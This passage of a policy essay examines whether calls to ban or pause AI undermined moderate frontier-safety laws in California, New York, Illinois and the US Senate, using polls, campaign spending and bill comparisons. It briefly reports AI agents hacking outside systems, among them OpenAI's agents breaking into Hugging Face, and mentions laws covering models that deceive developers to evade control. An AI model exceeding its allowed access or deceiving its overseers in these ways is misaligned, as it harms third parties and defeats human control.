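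The arguments Ball helped write for his own side covered open-source AI, the concentration of power, present harms and the proper role of the federal government. They did not include his claims that doomers led the groups behind the bill or that the Center for AI Safety had drafted it. He may have left these out because Colson would not have accepted them, or because he thought they didn't belong in a neutral survey. But the survey was an unusually good opportunity to test the claims on ordinary voters, so their absence may also suggest that he didn't consider them his side's best argument with those voters.

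Technology workers did not seem especially receptive to the opponents' case either. In the July survey, 64 percent of them wanted Newsom to sign the bill, according to the AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. If the charge worked in Silicon Valley, it probably persuaded a smaller group of founders and investors.

But opponents may not have needed to persuade the public. In the same survey, 47 percent of Californians said their representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16 percent said less likely. People also tend to overstate how much a bill matters to them when a pollster has just described it. A governor could therefore veto a popular AI bill with little political risk, so opponents could succeed by persuading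 only him and his advisers.

### Whether donors bought Americans' distrust

In November 2025, David Sacks claimed that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, which would explain results like these. This argument seems better suited to officials than to voters, because it gives politicians a reason to discount the polls, while voters hear that their own opinions are the product of propaganda.

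Sacks accurately reported that 83 percent of people in China and 39 percent in the United States saw more benefit than harm in AI. His figures match a 32-country survey that the polling firm Ipsos conducted in April and May 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) summarizes the survey.

The difference predates the campaigns he blamed for it. Stanford HAI reported that when Ipsos asked the same question in a survey published in early 2022, the figures were 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States. This was before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before the first pause letter. The gap was 43 points then and 44 points in 2024. Americans had become slightly more favorable to AI over those two years, when warnings about extinction first received wide publicity.

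Sacks could reply that the donors had started work before 2022, and that American opinion improved more slowly than elsewhere. The share who saw more benefits rose by 4 points in the United States, 8 in Britain and Canada, and 10 in Germany and France. But any explanation based on American donors also has to account for Britain and the Netherlands. Effective altruism began in Britain and has a strong presence there, yet British opinion improved twice as fast as American opinion. The Dutch, at 36 percent in 2024, were more skeptical than Americans.

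Distrust also did not keep rising as the campaigns grew. The share of Americans who told Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, before Sacks said that donors were manufacturing distrust. The share rose to 39 percent in 2026, when more people also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and fewer trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

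Americans' own explanations point mostly to other worries. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June of that year, and 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, those people gave their main reason in their own words:

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share of those who did |
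|---|---|
| AI weakens human abilities and connections | 27% |
| AI makes accurate information harder to find or recognize | 18% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% |
| Criminals and others may misuse AI | 11% |

Of these reasons, loss of control is the closest to what the donors' groups warn about, though the man Pew quoted on it was worried that society would regulate too slowly. About 10 percent of all adults gave that reason. Even if the donors had created all of those fears, and everyone who held them would otherwise have rated the risks as low, about 47 percent of Americans would still have rated the risks as high, compared with 25 percent who rated the benefits as high.

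This calculation is not decisive, because a warning about extinction could make someone generally uneasy about AI, and they might later explain that unease by citing schools or fake videos. Some Americans do worry about the largest risks. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) says that many people see AI as a danger to humanity as well as to their jobs, but it puts more weight on a general distrust of institutions and the belief that the economy is rigged for the rich.

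Other surveys support the analysts. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in any country surveyed and below the average of 54 percent. Nearly two thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. People who expect to lose work to AI and don't trust the government to help have enough reason to dislike it without any persuasion from donors.

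If a group had bought advertisements in randomly chosen cities, a researcher could test Sacks's claim by checking whether trust fell further in those cities than in others. If his claim is right, the campaigns should also have increased the specific fears they focused on, so a rise in concern about superintelligence would support it more than a rise in concern about homework.

He would also have to show that the effect was large enough to explain the 44-point gap. If campaigns had reached half of American adults and turned one in ten of them against AI, which would be a remarkable success, the American figure would have dropped by only 5 points.

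### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Elections offer a different kind of evidence, because campaigns usually test their messages and spend money on the ones that work. The AI industry's main election group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Andreessen's firm was therefore paying for political ads three years after he turned "doomer" into a political insult.

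The group's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state transparency law for frontier AI developers. Transformer reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, more than on any other race, and that he was the only candidate it had opposed. Transformer compared this to the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown, which made an example of one politician to warn others.

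Bores would have been an obvious target for the doomer charge. He supported moderate regulation of frontier models, with mandatory reporting and independent safety tests, but he also wanted the government to plan for an AI catastrophe, possibly with a kill switch. Super PACs concerned with AI safety spent well over twice as much to support him as Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, had already tied him to effective altruism in the press.

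According to Transformer, the advertisements instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, accepting donations from its employees, and receiving support from rival super PACs. Palantir sells data-analysis software to the military and immigration authorities, which makes it unpopular with many Democrats. Leading the Future was therefore suggesting that Bores was too close to a technology company, which is nearly the opposite of saying that he wanted to shut the industry down.

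The attack on Bores's outside support was closer to the doomer charge, since the groups supporting him cared about AI safety. But voters can resent millions of dollars from outside groups without knowing or caring what those groups believe about extinction. Voters could accept all three themes without thinking that Bores wanted to ban AI.

This choice suggests that the group's strategists did not consider the doomer charge their best message for Manhattan Democrats, but it doesn't prove that the charge would have failed. They may have found it effective but less so than attacking Bores's job at Palantir. Or they may have wanted to keep AI out of the campaign, because most voters prefer stricter rules and Bores was known for proposing them. A strategist in a Republican primary, where a job at Palantir would hurt a candidate less, might choose differently.

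Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time* reported about 39 percent of the vote for Micah Lasher, 34 for Bores and 11 for Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but its advertisements may not have caused his loss.

Lasher had been the favorite from the start. He had worked for Governor Hochul and for Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat after 34 years in Congress, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Some people thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* put total spending by super PACs at $27 million, so voters were hearing from several well-funded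 groups.

Lasher, the winner, did not treat the result as a verdict against regulation. He said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race "when it comes to protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". In his statement, Vlasto promised a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", the kind of language supporters of moderate regulation usually use, and did not claim that voters had rejected doomers.

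### Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign

Abdul El-Sayed went further than Bores. Running as a Democrat for the Senate in Michigan, he called for a pause in AI development in October 2026, and he won the seat in November. His victory shows that a candidate can support a pause and still win in a competitive state. Two months earlier, Democrats who might run for president had avoided the subject.

El-Sayed's win does not show that supporting the pause gained him votes. He was defending a seat that Democrats already held, in an election in which they won both houses of Congress. He began supporting the pause only weeks before the vote, after months of campaigning on other subjects. Without it, he might have won by a larger or smaller margin. To find out, a researcher could compare his support before and after the announcement with that of other Democrats on the Michigan ballot, or ask voters whether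 they had heard about his position.

El-Sayed's victory is even weaker evidence about the doomer charge, because an opponent who accused him of wanting to halt AI development would have been describing his actual policy. Supporters of moderate bills need to know how voters respond when an opponent says the same thing about a candidate who wants only safety tests and incident reports. Leading the Future had the money and a suitable candidate to test this in New York, but it ran ads about Palantir instead.

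## What happened to moderate bills as calls for a ban grew

Moderate bills did better as calls for a ban grew. If the calls had discredited those bills, we would expect them to have done worse. In 2023, the calls came from an open letter, a magazine article and a new protest group. By the end of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed both a moratorium on data centers and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Michigan had elected a senator who wanted a pause. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three states became the first to enact laws on the safety of frontier models.

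| Date | Calls to halt or slow AI | Moderate regulation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's pause letter; Yudkowsky's article in TIME | |
| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | PauseAI publishes its proposal | |
| September 2025 | | Newsom signs California's SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | |
| December 2025 | Sanders calls for a data center moratorium | Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act |
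| March 2026 | Sanders introduces his moratorium bill | |
| May 2026 | | Illinois legislators pass SB 315 |
| July 2026 | | Governor Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| August 2026 | Sanders asks three AI companies to pause | |
| September 2026 | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for a slower pace | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405; Senate talks stall |
| October 2026 | Abdul El-Sayed calls for a pause | |
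| December 2026 | A new group, Irreplaceable, campaigns to halt frontier AI | Congress still has no agreed bill |

Illinois is the most striking case. Two months after Sanders introduced his moratorium bill, SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

However, the number of laws passed doesn't show how much the bills were weakened. If supporters had to give up their strongest provisions to avoid being called doomers, calls for a ban could have done harm even though the bills passed.

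### What California gave up

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. They published their final report in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into law. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it took "a very light-touch approach".

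SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, while SB 53 requires them to explain what care they take but doesn't set a standard for that care.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
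| Safety plan | Published, and strict enough to meet the duty of reasonable care | Published, with content the company chooses and must then follow |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
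| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Power to change which models the law covers | A state agency, with a board's approval | The Legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

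The difference is large in practice. If a company spent $200 million on computing power for a model and found that it gave real help with making a pathogen, SB 1047 would have forbidden the company to release it, with a penalty of up to $20 million if the release led to deaths.

Under SB 53, if a company has promised in its published framework to hold back such a model, releasing it breaks the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. If the framework is vaguer, the company may be able to release the model legally, as long as it publishes an honest summary of the risk. A company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, only a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses.

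SB 53 did add one useful requirement, that large developers regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally before releasing them to customers.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53 than to SB 1047. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that it and SB 53 mirrored each other. Like SB 53, the final law relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, with no general duty of reasonable care. Hochul's office said at the signing that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline as in SB 1047, and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

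New York also requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required an audit every year. New York's law is therefore somewhat stricter than California's, but both are much weaker than SB 1047.

### Why the provisions disappeared

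The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and listed the changes. Legislators removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the bill's main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also exempted misleading statements that a company had made reasonably and in good faith.

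These changes address complaints about cost, liability and vague duties, which businesses also made about bills on hiring software and children's chatbots. The committee's account gives no sign that the sponsors dropped any provision to avoid being called doomers.

The bill's sponsors also make that explanation unlikely. Two of them, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, took the place of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, a controversial ally. But the Secure AI Project's leader had worked at Open Philanthropy, so the change was probably not an attempt to hide the bill's connection to effective altruism.

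SB 53 also addresses the fears of people called doomers more openly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener gave up much of the bill's power to make companies act safely, but he kept it on the subject that had attracted the doomer label.

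One of the cuts is relevant to the claim that modest rules will grow into a ban. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. In the final version, a state department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. This makes it harder for officials to expand the law on their own, but it also addresses a common complaint from businesses about uncertainty. The committee's staff did not say which concern led to the change.

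SB 53, the weaker bill, won about as much support in the Legislature as SB 1047. The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 and accepted the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The corresponding votes on SB 1047 were 32 to 1 and 30 to 9. But Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53. In a signing statement that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

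### Audits return

In 2026, Illinois restored one of the main provisions that California had dropped. This suggests that calls for a ban were not steadily forcing moderates to retreat, which would have made that year's laws weaker still. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state had done, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Developers must publish a redacted summary of each audit and give the full report to the state.

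The Illinois law otherwise resembles those in California and New York. It requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours, and it protects whistleblowers. Penalties can reach $3 million. As concessions, legislators delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. But they kept the audits over the objections of the trade group TechNet, which said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This was a practical objection, like Representative Zoe Lofgren's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 relied on standards that did not yet exist.

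At the signing, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, contrasted it with a ban, saying that the government had neither banned cars, electricity and air travel nor left them unregulated. His Senate counterpart, Mary Edly-Allen, had told a committee that the bill was "not about stopping innovation". People who defend calls for a ban expect moderates to benefit from this contrast, but the sponsors may equally have been protecting themselves against an accusation they expected. Either way, nobody in the Illinois House voted against the bill, so calls for a ban had not made it impossible to explain the difference.

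California returned to audits more cautiously. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 813 lets the state recognize independent organizations that check whether an AI system complies with state law. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules to keep them independent. Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

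The laws regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A developer that chooses an audit may find it easier to defend itself against a claim for harm. The laws bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking an assignment where a financial interest would compromise their judgment. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 worried about this kind of conflict of interest because Dan Hendrycks, whose organization helped write the bill, held shares in a company that sold AI safety tools.

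Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. He also asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing laws. The order lists possible measures, including stationing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Newsom was now considering a version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which critics had also called a "kill switch" and which was one of the most disputed parts of the bill he had vetoed.

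### Dean Ball's advice

Dean Ball had suggested this piecemeal approach in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* the day after the veto. He thought SB 1047 had tried to do too much at once. Its rule on checking the customers of computing clusters, for example, had received almost no public debate. He advised supporters to divide the bill into smaller parts, on subjects such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. He expected serious work on any one of them to produce something sensible.

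California's laws have followed that pattern fairly closely. SB 53 covers transparency and whistleblowers, and SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with audits. Ball was right that the parts could pass separately after the whole had failed. Legislators weren't necessarily following his advice, since the governor's experts had recommended much the same measures. McNerney said SB 813 put one of the experts' main recommendations into law, according to La Nación's *Las leyes en California que regulan el uso de la IA*.

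Dividing the bill also had a drawback. The parts that passed easily would not have forced a company to hold back a dangerous model. California has still not enacted the provisions that would have, which were SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A supporter who thought those two provisions were the point of the bill could fairly say that Ball's method saved only the less important parts.

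By 2026, legislators may also have had less need to split these measures into separate bills. Illinois put safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and mandatory audits in one bill, which passed more easily than SB 1047 had.

Ball had also warned against a broader "anti-AI" alliance. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should back a broad bill that also dealt with jobs, actors and disinformation. They did not do so with SB 53, which stayed focused on catastrophic risk even though labor groups supported it. So a narrow bill could attract broad support without becoming the sweeping bill Ball feared.

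### The Senate talks

The boldest moderate proposal of 2026 came from Congress and has not become a bill. On 11 September, Reuters reported that three senators were discussing a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to the Reuters story, which CNA published as *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent such risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

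According to a second Reuters story, carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products. In return, the industry would get preemption, meaning states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks.

The Senate negotiators' proposal went further than SB 1047 in some respects. California's bill would have let the developer make the first judgment about a model's risks, and the Attorney General would have had to ask a court to intervene. Under the Senate proposal, the government could block a release itself, and the company would have to go to court to challenge the decision.

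Cruz had dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical" in 2024 and led the Senate effort for the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Now he was negotiating over the duty at the center of SB 1047. This is the opposite of what we would expect if louder calls for a ban make politicians less willing to consider safety rules.

The negotiators soon disagreed about how far the law should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September Congress had almost run out of time to act before the November elections. Two days earlier, President Trump had said that the government already had adequate powers, which suggested that he might not sign a new law.

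On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He and others cited disagreement over substance, a short calendar and a reluctant president. Nobody involved gave Sanders's calls for a pause as a reason, though those calls could also have made a senator hesitate.

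After Democrats won both houses, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. By early December there was still no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, carried by WPXI. Senators had not agreed on preemption either.

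### Were the opponents right about a slippery slope?

Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that modest rules would lead to stricter ones, and in some ways that happened. Within a year of signing a transparency law, Newsom was considering a kill switch. Illinois copied California's law and added audits. Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws then asked companies to agree to slow development.

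The tightening has not gone nearly as far as a ban. None of the five state laws stops a company from training a model. Fear of a particular danger can also produce a strict proposal without a milder law coming first. Congress had passed no such law before the Senate proposal. The negotiators began discussing a power to block models after reports that AI agents had hacked outside systems and after researchers had resigned with public warnings. Reuters linked the pressure on Congress to both.

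The Trump administration had no wish to stop AI development, but it had already interrupted access to two frontier models without a new safety law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security in barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, and access returned about three weeks later. David Sacks defended the administration's position.

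Moderate rules and a pause are more closely connected in El-Sayed's campaign. His plan called for a federal agency that could inspect AI laboratories, stop them from releasing a model, and make them pause or shut down. An opponent of the Senate proposal could point out that El-Sayed, who wanted a pause, also wanted an agency with the power to block releases.

In November, Sacks predicted that Democrats would require federal approval of frontier models, and said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state" in which regulators suppressed opinions they disliked. This is another slippery slope argument, but it ends in censorship rather than a ban. Sacks could have cited a newly elected senator to support the doomer charge, but in these remarks he chose a warning more familiar to conservatives.

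### Which explanations fit the dates

Moderate regulation had several advantages after 2024 that did not depend on calls for a ban. The order of events shows which of these advantages could have helped each law.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 can't explain the first three frontier laws, because Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker had signed them before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The incidents may have helped SB 813 and AB 1405, since Newsom referred to concerns about recent incidents when he signed the bills. They better explain the Senate talks and Newsom's executive order.

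The heads of the AI laboratories spoke up even later. Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, three days after Newsom signed the two audit laws and a day after Reuters described the Senate talks. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed attention. Their support may have encouraged Newsom's order of 18 September, but it came too late to have caused any of the five state laws.

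It became harder to claim that only doomers and enemies of technology wanted to slow AI down, because the heads of two leading AI companies wanted it too. According to Constantin, Sacks answered that the companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He complained that they wanted favors from the government in return, which is different from accusing them of wanting to end the industry.

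Weaker provisions explain more of the early success. SB 53 and the RAISE Act required much less of companies than SB 1047 had, and SB 813 left audits voluntary. But this explanation fits Illinois less well, since the state added a demanding requirement and still passed its bill with no votes against it in the House.

Support from AI companies helps fill that gap. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic had pressed for changes to it. Anthropic then supported SB 53, and both companies supported SB 315 throughout its passage. A legislator who hears that a rule will drive AI companies away can ask why two of the leading ones want it. The companies supported these bills partly because the provisions were weaker, so the two explanations overlap. Several trade groups still opposed SB 53, and TechNet objected to audits in Illinois.

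The expert report mattered most in California. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and the report let him sign a frontier safety law without abandoning that position. It probably mattered less in other states, although Illinois legislators copied a law based on it.

Newsom's situation had also changed, as he was due to leave office in January 2027 and had not ruled out running for president. His growing willingness to regulate AI extended beyond frontier safety. On 30 September 2026, his last day to sign bills before leaving, he approved a ban on employers relying on AI to decide whom to fire. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 7, a broader bill with a similar rule. He said that California had to "do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

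Public concern may have pushed politicians in the same direction. In a September 2026 poll reported by the Associated Press, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. After the midterms, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Ban campaigns could have contributed to this concern, but so could job losses, electricity bills and the hacking incidents.

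### How much harm the record could hide

The record suggests that calls for a ban do not do great damage to moderate bills. But too many other things changed at the same time to conclude that the calls helped them.

Calls for a ban could still have done a smaller amount of harm to moderate bills. Suppose, for illustration, that company support and weaker provisions raised a typical bill's chance of becoming law from 20 to 70 percent, and calls for a ban then lowered it to 60 percent. Most such bills would still pass, so the harm would be hard to see in the timeline. If the calls had instead lowered the chance back to 20 percent, three frontier safety laws in ten months would have been very unlikely.

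The five laws are also a biased sample, because they leave out bills that failed, notably Utah's HB 286. The Dossier attacked that bill as the work of effective altruists, and its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later withdrew it. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors, so their laws are weak evidence of whether the doomer charge works in a state that Republicans control.

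Not all Republican legislators have been receptive to the doomer charge, though. Every Republican who voted on SB 315 in the Illinois House supported it. In Congress, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, joined a Democrat in proposing that the government be able to order an AI product shut down. In November, Moran became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, which Lau and colleagues say already has more than two dozen members from both parties. Crediting the doomer charge with the withdrawal of the Utah bill would require evidence that Fiefia withdrew it because of the attack on its supporters, rather than because of objections to its contents or pressure from Washington over state AI laws.
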